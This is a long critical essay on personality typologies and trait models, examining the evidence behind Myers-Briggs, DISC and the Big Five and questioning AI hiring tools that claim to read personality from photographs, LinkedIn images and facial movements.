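In *Psychological Types*, published in German in 1921 and in English in 1923, the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung classified people without reference to their bodies. He distinguished extraverts, whose energy is directed towards the outer world, from introverts, whose energy is directed inwards. He added that people take in information mainly through the senses or through intuition, and judge it mainly by thinking or by feeling. Jung based these distinctions on observation and reading rather than measurement, and he cautioned that "every individual is an exception to the rule".

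Katharine Briggs, an American writer, had been developing her own typology from biographies when she read Jung and adopted his instead. During the Second World War, her daughter Isabel Myers began turning Jung's ideas into a questionnaire. *Creating Clarity*, a defence of the questionnaire by its publisher, the Myers-Briggs Company, dates the first version to 1943. Briggs and Myers added a fourth pair, judging and perceiving, which separates people who like an orderly life from people who like to keep their options open. Four two-way choices give 16 types, each with a four-letter code such as ISTJ. Whether the questionnaire works does not depend on its creators' training, though critics often mention that neither woman was a psychologist.

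According to the *MBTI® Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009), each person "inherently belongs to one of the 16 types". Nobody can be slightly ISTJ, although a person can have a more or less clear preference for each letter.

DISC goes back to *Emotions of Normal People* (1928), in which the American psychologist William Moulton Marston classified behaviour by whether people find their surroundings hostile or friendly, and whether they act on those surroundings or give way. His four patterns were dominance, inducement, submission and compliance. Other people later built questionnaires on his scheme, and publishers chose more flattering names. In the version sold as DiSC, the letters stand for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. DISC reports often score a person on each of the four and then describe them by the highest, as "a high D", for example.

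### Two candidates near the cut-off

Suppose three applicants take an extraversion scale on which the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The publisher labels everyone above 50 an extravert (E) and everyone else an introvert (I). Anna scores 51, Ben 49 and Carla 70. An employer who sees only the letters will conclude that Anna is like Carla, who scored 19 points higher, and unlike Ben, who scored two points lower.

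If the three take the test again, Anna may well change type. The Myers-Briggs Company reports a retest correlation of 0.86 for its extraversion–introversion scale, from 1,721 people who took the questionnaire twice within 15 weeks. If scores follow a bell curve, people who first score x standard deviations above the average will score rx above it the second time, on average, and their scores will vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance of falling below the cut-off is therefore

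Φ(−rx/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Anna, with x = 0.1, has a 43% chance of becoming an introvert. For Carla, with x = 2, the chance is less than 1 in 2,000. Anna's personality need not have changed at all, since a different answer to one or two questions is enough.

A Myers-Briggs type has four letters, each assigned by a cut-off on a separate scale. *Mind to move*, a study of how runners of different types move, cites data in which 84% to 96% of people kept the same letter on any one scale after four weeks, with a median of 90%. If letters change independently, about 66% of people (0.9⁴) will keep all four, which is close to the 65% that *Creating Clarity* reports over four weeks.

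Critics of the questionnaire often say that 50% of people change type within five weeks. The company reasonably objects that this figure comes from a 1979 study of a version it no longer sells. But in the company's own data for the version it released in 2018, only about half of people kept all four letters over intervals of up to 15 weeks. The company points out that 6% would do so if the 16 types were assigned at random, and that 90% of people kept at least three letters. When a single letter changed, it was usually the least clear one, as we would expect from Anna's example.

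The instability comes mainly from the cut-offs. *The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)*, a review of a very short Big Five questionnaire, reports average retest correlations from 0.69 to 0.78 across 17 versions. The Myers-Briggs scales compare well, at 0.81 to 0.86. If a publisher split each Big Five scale in two, people would also move between the resulting 32 types.

Splitting a scale also loses information. When two measures are jointly normal, splitting one at its median multiplies their correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. An extraversion score that correlated at 0.20 with sales would correlate at only 0.16 once the publisher reduced it to a letter.

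### Looking for the gap between types

If the types were real, most people would score far from the cut-off, and unstable labels would matter less. Myers-Briggs scores sometimes formed two humps in particular groups, and Lord (1958), in *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, devised a statistical test of whether chance could explain them. Stricker and Ross (1962), in *An Assessment of Some Structural Properties of the Jungian Personality Typology*, found no marked sign of two humps. If people on either side of the cut-off differ in kind, other measures should also change abruptly there, but with one exception Stricker and Ross found no such change.

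McCrae and Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, reached the same conclusion with 468 adults. They had a Big Five questionnaire that competed with the Myers-Briggs, but their result agrees with that of Stricker and Ross, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, then the publisher of the Myers-Briggs.

Scores that form a single hump can still come from distinct types of people. Two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped spread form one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, men are on average about 13 centimetres taller than women, yet the heights of a mixed crowd usually form one hump. The American psychologist Paul Meehl therefore developed taxometric analysis, which uses several signs of a supposed type together.

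Suppose that extraverts enjoy parties, talk readily to strangers and dislike being alone. If extraverts and introverts are two types, and these signs are unrelated among people of the same type, then the signs go together in the population only because extraverts tend to show all three. A researcher can sort people by how much they like parties, divide them into slices, and calculate the covariance of the other two signs within each slice, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In a slice where a share p of the people are extraverts, the covariance is

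p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂,

where D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two types' averages on the two signs. The covariance is near zero among the people who like parties least and most, because almost everyone in those slices belongs to one type. It peaks where the slice is half and half. A continuous trait should produce no such peak.

Arnau, Green and colleagues (2003) applied two taxometric methods to the Myers-Briggs and two other Jungian questionnaires in *Are Jungian Preferences Really Categorical?* All three questionnaires appeared to measure continuous dimensions. Researchers at that time usually judged taxometric graphs by eye, and skewed answers could create a peak that falsely suggested types. Later researchers compared their graphs with simulated data, some generated from types and some from a continuous trait. Because the older practice erred towards finding types, the study's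 failure to find Jung's types is more convincing.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 317 findings on personality and mental disorder from studies that had used such simulations. Findings that a characteristic was continuous outnumbered findings of a distinct type by five to one. The most plausible types included problem gambling and autism, but no ordinary personality trait.

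The Myers-Briggs Company defends its types by comparing them to handedness. It argues that someone who sometimes acts like an extravert may still prefer introversion, just as most people use both hands but prefer one. Handedness is a good example of the distinct categories the theory needs. Few people write equally well with either hand, and a taxometric study by Milan Dragovic and colleagues (2008) concluded that hand preference is discrete. But most people score near the middle of the extraversion scale.

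SIOP's *On “New” Personality Types*, written for work psychologists, discusses a more recent search for types that started from traits. In a 2018 study, Martin Gerlach and colleagues looked for clusters in Big Five questionnaires that about 1.5 million people had filled in online. They found four combinations of traits that were more common than chance would produce. These combinations are denser regions of a continuous distribution, with many people between them, so they do not divide applicants into four types.

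The evidence for types is poor, but the Myers-Briggs scales do overlap with four of the Big Five traits. The company cites an analysis of seven studies, with 2,243 people in total, that compared the scales with Big Five scores and corrected for measurement error. Ignoring direction, the correlations were 0.79 with extraversion, 0.65 with openness, 0.53 with conscientiousness and 0.42 with agreeableness. The Myers-Briggs has no scale for the fifth trait, neuroticism. Clearer Thinking, which makes online psychology tools, found that the Big Five predicted life outcomes better than a Myers-Briggs-style test, and that the Big Five lost a good deal of accuracy without neuroticism.

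### Why the descriptions feel accurate

Many people who are assigned a personality type find its description uncannily accurate. In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, handed each of them what he said was an individual profile. The students rated the accuracy of their profiles at an average of 4.3 out of 5. They had all received the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. It described the reader as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

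The Forer effect works because such statements are true of nearly everyone, and because readers search their memories for examples that fit. It is stronger when the statements are flattering. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a personality test is accurate, whether the test uses a questionnaire or a camera. In *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) quote the personality software company Crystal as claiming 80% accuracy, a figure based partly on its users' own ratings and endorsements.

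The Myers-Briggs Company has a good answer to the charge that its descriptions are no better than horoscopes. In one study it cites, 1,886 people rated how well type descriptions fitted them. People of each of the 16 types gave their own type's description the highest average rating, even above those of types that differed by one letter. Forer's students could not have shown such a preference because they all received the same description.

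However, people who have just reported on a questionnaire that they like quiet evenings will recognise themselves in a description of someone who likes quiet evenings. The ratings also fell gradually for 13 of the types as more letters differed, which we would expect if the descriptions summarise four continuous scales. The descriptions therefore contain information, but recognising oneself in them is not evidence for separate types.

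### From dictionaries to the Big Five and HEXACO

The trait models began with word lists. Psychologists reasoned that people coin words for the most important differences among themselves, so a dictionary should contain the important traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed nearly 18,000 English words that can describe people, of which about 4,500 referred to stable traits. Raymond Cattell later grouped these into 35 clusters, few enough for people to use in rating one another.

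Researchers then needed to find out which descriptions go together. If people who get high ratings for "organised" also tend to get high ratings for "punctual" and "thorough", one underlying difference may account for all three. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of such differences, or factors, that reproduce the correlations among many ratings. Each word has a loading on each factor, which expresses how strongly it is connected with it. If the factors are unrelated to one another, the correlation between words i and j that they account for is

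r = λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂ + …,

where λᵢ₁ is the loading of word i on the first factor. If "organised" loads at 0.7 on a single factor and "punctual" at 0.6, the two words should correlate at 0.42. The computer finds the loadings, but the researcher chooses how many factors to keep and what to call them.

In 1961 two United States Air Force psychologists, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, analysed ratings from eight samples and found five recurring factors. Other researchers found similar factors using fuller word lists. None of these researchers had started from a theory that there should be five. Lewis Goldberg named the factors the Big Five in 1981.

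HEXACO came from applying the same method to more languages. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues (2004) compared studies of personality words in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and found six recurring factors. The sixth, honesty-humility, runs from sincere and fair to greedy and boastful. The model also groups some characteristics differently among the other traits. A quick temper, for instance, counts towards neuroticism in the Big Five but towards low agreeableness in HEXACO.

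Much of the evidence for these traits comes from sources other than dictionaries. Self-reports agree moderately with ratings from people who know the person well, and trait scores remain fairly stable over years. Christopher Soto (2019) repeated tests of 78 published links between the Big Five and outcomes such as health, relationships and work. About 87% of the attempts found the expected link, though it was typically somewhat weaker than in the original study.

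Critics dispute how much the factors explain. Jack Block (1995) objected that the five depend on which words researchers include and on judgements they make during the analysis, and that they are not based on a theory of personality. HEXACO lends this some support, since researchers using much the same method still disagree about whether there are five traits or six. The five factors may also not be universal. Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 632 Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, and did not find the five factors. Their results suggested two broad ones, prosociality and industriousness.

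Walter Mischel raised an older objection in 1968, arguing that behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Defenders of traits replied that a trait describes a person's average behaviour over many occasions, which is much more predictable than a single act. This is a good reply, but it does not help an employer judge a trait such as conscientiousness from a single interview, because ten minutes of video may not be a fair sample of the person's behaviour.

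### What hiring products report

Most systems that score recorded interviews use trait models such as the Big Five, while DISC is more common in tools that analyse written material. As Rhea and colleagues describe, Crystal turns a CV or LinkedIn profile into DISC scores, and its competitor Humantic AI reports both DISC and the Big Five.

Crystal expresses the four DISC scores as percentages that add up to 100, so a candidate can score higher on dominance only by scoring lower on something else. If one person is rated 8 out of 10 on all four qualities and another is rated 2 out of 10 on all four, both get 25% for each quality when the ratings are converted to shares of the total. Even if they are accurate, such percentages are a poor basis for ranking people against each other, because they describe the balance of qualities within one person.

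The publishers of the best-known type tests do not recommend them for hiring. The Myers-Briggs Company notes that applicants can easily tell what each question measures and give the answers they think the employer wants. It also expects people to settle on their type in a conversation about the results, which would let candidates pick whichever type suits the vacancy. According to Rhea and colleagues, the DiSC website does not recommend using the scores to screen applicants. If a product estimates DISC profiles by some other means, its maker still has to show that the profiles are useful for hiring.

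Using the Big Five avoids that problem, but it does not show that the software works. Rhea and colleagues treat the meaning of a trait, the accuracy of a test and its value in hiring as separate assumptions. Decades of research on Big Five questionnaires bear on what the traits mean, but on accuracy only for the questionnaires themselves. Software that infers the same traits from a face or voice would still need its own accuracy tests.

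In *Stronger Together*, Leutner and Chamorro-Premuzic (2018) call the Big Five the "universal currency" of personality research. They consider video and voice profiling promising and want psychologists to keep testing the validity, reliability and fairness of each new format.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a suitable check in 1959. They measured several traits by several methods and compared all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Suppose a voice program's conscientiousness scores correlate at 0.2 with a conscientiousness questionnaire, but at 0.8 with the program's own extraversion scores. Questionnaires normally show only a modest relation between these two traits, so the program is probably measuring one thing, perhaps fluency, and reporting it under two names.

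## Personality from a still photograph

The psychologists of the 1920s measured single features on a few dozen people, so they could have missed a weak pattern spread over the whole face. Researchers can now search for such a pattern with neural networks, programs that adjust many thousands of weights until their output fits a set of examples. Networks trained on thousands of photographs produce scores that agree with personality questionnaires somewhat better than chance. It is much less clear whether this agreement comes from the shape of the face or from how people choose to be photographed.

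### First impressions

In 2006 Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, psychologists at Princeton, showed students photographs of unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated strongly with those of other people who had no time limit, and extra time mainly made the students more confident. Even three-year-olds judged character from faces consistently in a 2014 study cited by Dolan (2026) in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*.

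Willis and Todorov compared judges' ratings with those of other judges. They had no information about whether the people in the photographs were trustworthy, so their experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, a distinction Hollingworth had drawn ninety years earlier. Todorov attributes the agreement to overgeneralisation. People notice an obvious feature, such as a smile or a sign of someone's sex or ethnic group, and infer a character to match. The Long and Short's *Face value* describes a talk in which the speaker showed black and white faces to a mostly white group of students. The students guessed that he was testing whether they would rate the black faces as more criminal, but did so anyway.

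A shared impression can affect a person's life even if it is false. In 2005, Todorov and colleagues found that the candidate who looked more competent to strangers had won about 70% of the United States Senate races they examined. Voters may have preferred candidates who looked competent, so a score based on looks can predict success without measuring any trait.

Software can reproduce such impressions. Dolan reports experiments in which general-purpose AI models judged people's competence and likely criminality from arbitrary facial features, much as humans do. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a network designed to predict apparent personality, and warns that its scores reflect "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality" and should not inform high-stakes decisions. Even if such a network accurately predicted an interviewer's impression of a candidate, it could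 still be useless for judging how hard the candidate will work.

Dolan adds that facial structure provides no real information about a person's traits. Testing that claim requires a measure of personality that is not based on judgments of the face.

### A network trained on questionnaires

For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues advertised on social networks for Russian-speaking volunteers. In return for a free personality report, the volunteers answered a 75-item self-report Big Five questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. The instructions asked for a neutral expression, good lighting, no make-up and a direct look at the camera. The researchers discarded careless answers and photographs that were doctored or showed strongly turned heads or obvious emotional expressions. They trained a separate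 neural network to remove photographs of celebrities. Of 25,202 volunteers, 12,447 remained, with 31,367 images.

The researchers converted each image to black and white, cropped it and aligned it so that the pupils were in a standard position. One network, trained on about two million photographs from the web to give similar numbers for pictures of the same person but not for pictures of different people, then reduced each face to 128 numbers. A second network estimated the five traits from those numbers. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the volunteers, with separate versions for men and women, and tested it on the remaining 505 men and 740 women. They then measured how closely its estimates correlated with the volunteers' self-reports.

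| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The average correlation between the estimates and the self-reports is 0.24. For two people picked at random, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher self-report 58% of the time. With 1,245 people in the test, this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

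However, the photograph helps little in estimating one person's score. An employer who ignored the photographs and guessed the average for everybody would have a typical error of one standard deviation. At best, predictions with correlation r reduce this to √(1 − r²) standard deviations, which is 0.97 when r is 0.24, an improvement of 3%. Kachur and colleagues accept that their method "can hardly replace traditional personality measures" and suggest using it where speed matters more than accuracy. They list two companies, AIPictor and BestFitMe, among their employers.

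Surprisingly, the network estimated conscientiousness best. In the earlier studies of ordinary photographs that Kachur and colleagues tabulate, human judges usually did best on extraversion, with correlations of up to 0.42, and never exceeded 0.16 for conscientiousness. Conscientious volunteers may have followed the instructions more carefully, and the network could have detected the resulting differences in light and angle. Cropping the pictures and removing bad ones would reduce such differences but not eliminate them.

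Age could also explain some of the correlation. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, people tend to become more conscientious as they grow older, and age shows in the face. If conscientiousness correlates with age at 0.2 and a network can estimate age with a correlation of 0.9, the network could reach 0.18 for conscientiousness by estimating age alone. That is half the figure for men. Kachur and colleagues trained separate models for men and women, but they did not adjust the published correlations for age.

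The researchers acknowledge that make-up, camera angle, slight expressions and everything else people choose when they photograph themselves may carry information about personality, and that the study cannot separate these effects from those of the face. They propose treating a selfie as behaviour.

### The Photo Big 5

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and two other economists used an updated version of this network, trained on data from 128,453 people, to study people's careers. They started with the LinkedIn profiles of people who had graduated from 110 American business schools between 2000 and 2023. They obtained personality scores, which they call the Photo Big 5, for 96,909 graduates with a first job in the United States, 70,593 of them men. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on an economics blog, responded favorably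 to the paper, while Gizmodo called it "AI phrenology".

The economists fitted a formula that weights the five scores to match the graduates' pay in their first job after business school. They then ranked the graduates by predicted pay and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The "desirable" personality in this study is therefore the combination of scores that went with high pay in the same data. The gap between the two groups changed as the economists held more factors constant.

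| Held constant | Pay gap, men | Pay gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Also attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Also age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Also business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

These figures come from the March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the later version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) do not report pay gaps between fifths. They still claim that the scores predict outcomes about as well as race, attractiveness and educational background do, and they add that people earn more when their scores suit the demands of their occupation.

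The largest drop in the men's gap, from 10.9% to 4.6%, comes when the economists control for attractiveness, apparent age, facial expression, glasses, lighting, blur and signs of editing, all of which software can measure in a photo. More than half of the 10.9% gap was therefore tied to things other than personality. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap comes from things the software did not measure, such as the quality of a haircut or a suit.

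Even the uncorrected gaps are small compared with the differences in pay between individuals. The averages of the top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the men's gap of 8.4% means that pay predicted from the photograph has a standard deviation of about 3%. A quarter of the men earned less than about $89,000 and a quarter more than about $179,000, which suggests that actual pay has a standard deviation of roughly 50% on the logarithmic scale the economists used. Dividing 3 by 50 gives a correlation of about 0.06 between predicted and actual pay, so a man with an above-median score has a 52% chance of above-median pay. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.08 for women, and about 0.03 for both sexes with all the controls.

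Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained, but say the same is true of grades, test scores and the rank of a candidate's school, which employers use anyway. That is a fair point about hiring in general, but some of their comparisons make the photo scores look better than they should. They note that men's pay rises by 1.4% with each standard deviation of attractiveness, and call this much smaller than the 4.3% gap between the top and bottom fifths of photo scores. The same comparison for attractiveness would give a gap of 2.8 × 1.4%, or 3.9%, which is almost as large.

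### What the graduates' records leave out

Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where two of the economists work, notes that none of these graduates took a personality test for the study. The evidence that the scores reflect personality comes from Kachur and colleagues' volunteers. Most of them were white, spoke Russian and were not trying to impress an employer when they uploaded their pictures.

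The scores seem to have changed meaning when they were derived from LinkedIn photos. In the Russian men's questionnaires, conscientiousness correlated at 0.41 with agreeableness and at -0.12 with openness. In the photo scores of the men with business degrees, those correlations were -0.30 and 0.64. The photo scores for openness and extraversion correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.25 in the questionnaires. Business graduates may differ from Russian volunteers, but probably not enough to reverse the correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness. By Campbell and Fiske's test, several of the men's five photo scores appear to measure partly the same thing.

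The pay is also an estimate. The data company Revelio Labs calculated it with a statistical model from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The model could give two consultants at the same level in the same office the same figure, even if one had negotiated a much better salary. The study therefore shows that people with different photographs tend to hold different kinds of jobs, but it provides little evidence about who earns more in the same job.

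The photographs were also often taken too late for the purpose. Software estimated the men's average age in the pictures at 34, although they had finished business school at 30. A banker who has done well can afford a good photographer, so in some cases the job may have affected how the person looked in the picture. The study's longest-lasting differences, in how long people stayed in their first job, have a similar weakness. Men in the top fifth stayed 20% longer, and women 37% longer. But people who neglect their LinkedIn profiles will appear never to have changed jobs, and they will also keep old photographs. Controlling for graduation year and apparent age only partly corrects for this.

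Guenzel and colleagues offer three replies, two of which are tests of reliability. In the first test, they compared LinkedIn pictures of 273 people with business school directory photographs taken eight years earlier on average. A person who scored one point higher in the directory scored about 0.6 points higher on LinkedIn. In the second, they ran photographs from psychology laboratories through the network, and the scores differed much more between people than between neutral and smiling pictures of the same person. These tests show that something about a person's pictures is stable, but it could be age, ancestry or a lasting preference for a hairstyle.

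The economists' remaining argument is better evidence of validity. In questionnaire research, conscientiousness and extraversion are the traits most favourable to job performance, and men whose photos scored higher on these traits earned more. However, the link between men's conscientiousness scores and pay disappeared when the economists compared graduates of the same school. Over the next five years, higher conscientiousness scores were associated with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women. The trait might work differently for the two sexes, but these mixed results do little to confirm that the network is measuring conscientiousness.

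The researchers also used records from several leading business schools to check whether the photo scores merely reflected academic ability. The scores were only weakly related to grades and test results, and adding these to the formula left the pay gap at 22% for men and about 16% for women. But the women's figure comes from 217 people, and none of the five scores reliably predicted their pay. Ranking people by whichever combination of scores best fits their pay will produce a gap even if the scores are random numbers, and that gap can be large in a small group.

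### Genes, hormones and the way others treat us

Guenzel and colleagues propose three links between face and personality. Genes influence both, hormones affect both during development, and people treat us according to our looks, which may shape how we behave. Kachur and colleagues add a fourth, the ancient idea that habitual expressions change the face.

Studies of twins and families attribute 30% to 60% of the differences in Big Five traits to genes, and genes plainly shape faces. But the link requires the same genes, or genes that people tend to inherit together, to affect both. If h² is the share of a characteristic's variation that comes from genes, and the genetic influences on a facial measure and a trait correlate at g, genes alone produce a correlation of

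r = h(face) × h(trait) × g.

If the shares are 70% for the facial measure and 40% for the trait, and g is 0.1, the correlation is √0.7 × √0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.05. For the correlation to reach the 0.24 that Kachur and colleagues report, g would have to be about 0.45, which would be remarkable for two characteristics with no known developmental connection.

Research on hormones has focused on testosterone and the ratio of a face's width to its height. Small studies linked wide faces to aggression and risk-taking. Michal Kosinski (2017) compared the ratio with 55 questionnaire scales in 137,163 people and found no substantial link with any of them. Questionnaires may miss some aggressive behaviour, but a strong effect should have shown up. In Undark's *Facing Facts*, Lisa DeBruine, who studies faces at the University of Glasgow, calls work on the ratio "a real mess", largely because researchers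 measure faces inconsistently.

There is better evidence that the way people are treated affects their behavior, at least over short periods. Mark Snyder and colleagues (1977) had men talk by telephone to women they had never met, after showing each man a photograph supposedly of his partner. Women whose partners thought they were attractive behaved more warmly during the call, though they did not know about the photographs. Years of such treatment might make a person more sociable. People with childlike faces, whom others expect to be warm and submissive, might likewise become more so.

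If this is how it works, looks may also affect pay directly, without changing personality. INFORMS's *New Study Unveils Career Impact of Attractiveness* (2025) reports that attractive business graduates earned 2.4% more over 15 years, and that the advantage was greatest in sociable fields such as management and consulting. Colleagues and clients may prefer dealing with them. An employer who used photos to score candidates for conscientiousness would then be repeating other people's favouritism towards attractive people.

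### A smile mistaken for honesty

The clearest example of a photographic confound is a 2016 study in which the engineers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by a headshot with high accuracy, according to Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*. They used identification photographs for the convicted men, some from a Chinese police department, but pictures from the web for the others.

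Technotrends' *Predicting Criminal Behavior* lists three average differences that Wu and Zhang reported between the two groups. In the criminals, the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller, the curve of the lip was 23.4% larger, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together.

The angle gives the problem away. Draw a line from the tip of the nose to each corner of the mouth. If each corner lies a distance w to the side of the nose and d below it, the angle between the lines is

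2 × arctan(w/d).

With w at 25 millimetres and d at 30, the angle is 80 degrees. A modest smile that moves each corner of the mouth 5 millimetres outwards and 5 upwards makes w 30 and d 25, so the angle becomes 2 × arctan(30/25), or 100 degrees. The unsmiling face therefore has an angle about a fifth smaller, which is the difference Wu and Zhang found. Smiling also flattens the upper lip, which is consistent with the second difference. Smiling does not move the eyes apart, but differences in cameras, distance or head position between the two sources might explain the difference in eye spacing.

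Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington pointed out that the program might be detecting expressions, and Wu acknowledged the possibility. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov made the same objection in *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, noting that the non-criminals in the published examples smile faintly and wear white-collared shirts. They argue that a program trained on such data makes old prejudices look objective. Convictions are also an imperfect record of crime, since police and judges may be harsher on men they think look criminal. Wu and Zhang later conceded that treating conviction as criminality was a "serious oversight", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrection of phrenology?* (2020).

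More pictures from the same two sources would only have made the program better at telling the sources apart. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* attributes the apparent success of this kind of research to flawed experimental design. An employer could easily make the same mistake by training a network on staff portraits of its best employees and snapshots from rejected applicants. The network could reach high accuracy by recognising the style of the firm's photographer.

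Kachur and colleagues avoided this error because all their volunteers supplied their own pictures under the same instructions, and the researchers removed pictures with obvious smiles. But volunteers still chose which pictures to send. In a 2017 study, Kosinski and Yilun Wang used dating-site photographs to guess whether people were gay. The anthropologist Carwil Bjork-James raised the same objection to that study, telling Undark that people pick the photograph that suits the site. The network associated glasses with gay men, and Kosinski acknowledged that this might be a matter of fashion.

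The choice of photograph can also convey social class. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed from dating-site photographs whether someone was rich or poor, and were right about 57% of the time. With photographs taken under standard conditions, which the people pictured had not chosen, accuracy fell to 51.5%, a loss of nearly four-fifths of the advantage over chance.

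Ethnicity is harder to remove because it affects the face itself. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for it, but had to infer it from names and photographs. Their classification correlated with students' self-reports at 0.77 for black students and only 0.51 for Hispanic students. A control with a correlation of 0.51 removes roughly a quarter (0.51²) of the bias, so some of the remaining pay gap may reflect ethnicity.

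### Separating bone structure from self-presentation

Researchers could settle much of this by obtaining two pictures of each person, one chosen by the person and one taken in a studio with fixed lights and a fixed camera, after everybody had washed off make-up, covered their hair and adopted a neutral expression. They would train one network on each kind of picture and test both on new people. Self-presentation could not be the main explanation if studio pictures predicted conscientiousness as well as chosen ones, but it would be if the correlation fell from 0.35 with chosen pictures to 0.05 with studio pictures. With as many test subjects as Kachur and colleagues had, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so the two outcomes would be easy to distinguish.

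Accurate predictions from the studio photographs could still depend on age, ethnicity and class, which also show in a washed face. Comparing siblings of the same sex would remove most differences of ancestry and upbringing, and the researchers could adjust for age. They should also ask colleagues or friends to rate each person's traits, in case the face is related only to how people like to describe themselves. Finally, they could blank out the face in the chosen pictures and leave the hair, collar and background, since any remaining accuracy could not come from bone structure.

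S. Hu and colleagues (2017) have come closest so far to a studio test, using three-dimensional scans they made under controlled conditions. According to Kachur and colleagues' summary, the correlations with the five traits were between 0.11 and 0.21 for 405 men, and between -0.06 and 0.11 for 429 women. The women's results are barely distinguishable from zero, whereas Kachur's network did better with women than with men on most traits. Hu and colleagues worked with far fewer faces, which may explain part of the difference. On this evidence, face shape may be weakly related to personality in men, but there is little sign of a relationship in women.

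The answer matters to an employer because the two explanations lead to different objections. If the scores depend on bone structure, candidates cannot change them. Guenzel and colleagues stress that they do not advocate using the scores in hiring, and call such use statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They note that even if a firm adjusted the scores so that every ethnic group did equally well, it would still be rejecting some white men in favour of others because of their faces. People would also have less reason to improve themselves, since becoming more dependable, for example, would not change their faces.

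If the scores depend on self-presentation, candidates can change them in an afternoon. Guenzel and colleagues see an advantage in photographs because they may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires, which applicants can answer to please. That advantage would last only until applicants learned which lighting, glasses and expressions raise their scores, and the scores would then partly depend on who could afford advice.

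## What facial movements reveal

A vendor who scores smiles and frowns in a video can fairly say that this is not physiognomy, because it measures what a face does rather than how it looks. But inferring a personality trait from a movement usually takes two steps. The first is to infer an emotion from the movement, such as anxiety from a frown. The second is to infer a lasting tendency from the emotion, such as concluding that a candidate who was anxious in the video is an anxious person. Psychologists have studied the first step for decades and still disagree about it, but they have paid much less attention to the second.

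### How software codes a smile

In 1978 the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which coders use to describe facial movements without interpreting them. It assigns a number to each movement that a trained observer can distinguish. When the corners of the lips rise in a smile, a coder records action unit 12. If the muscle around the eye also contracts, lifting the cheeks and wrinkling the skin beside the eyes, the coder adds action unit 6. Many psychologists have taken this combination, called a Duchenne smile after a nineteenth-century French physician, as a sign of real enjoyment, but a FACS coder records only the movements, as 6 + 12.

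*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that human coders train for many weeks and that experts agree on individual action units at about 0.80. Software works faster. It typically finds the face in each frame, locates landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and uses these and the texture of the skin to estimate which action units are present. It learns from images that people have already coded.

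With good light and a face turned to the camera, the best programs match human coders about 90% of the time. In a 2017 contest on everyday pictures, 38 programs trained on a million images fell below 83%, and even that figure flatters them. If a movement appears in one picture in ten, a program that never reports it is right 90% of the time. A stricter measure, F1, combines precision (P), the share of reported movements that are real, with recall (R), the share of real movements that the program reports:

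F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The contest programs scored below 0.65. A program with precision and recall both at 0.65 misses about a third of the movements, and about a third of the movements it reports did not happen. Accuracy for a webcam interview in a bedroom probably falls between the laboratory and contest results.

### Ekman's basic emotions

Ekman argued that a few emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems such as threats and losses, and that each has its own signal. The six on his best-known list are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. In anger, for example, the brows come down, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Ekman also held that people learn display rules, which are customs about who may show which emotion to whom. He thought these rules lead people to hide or exaggerate their expressions, so a face does not always show what a person feels.

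Most of the supporting evidence comes from experiments in which people match photographs of posed faces to emotion words. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which people chose the expected answer about 85% of the time in Western countries and 72% of the time in cultures less similar to them. But in 95% of the studies, participants chose from a short list of answers. When researchers offer "determined" or "puzzled" as a description of a scowling face, people often choose it.

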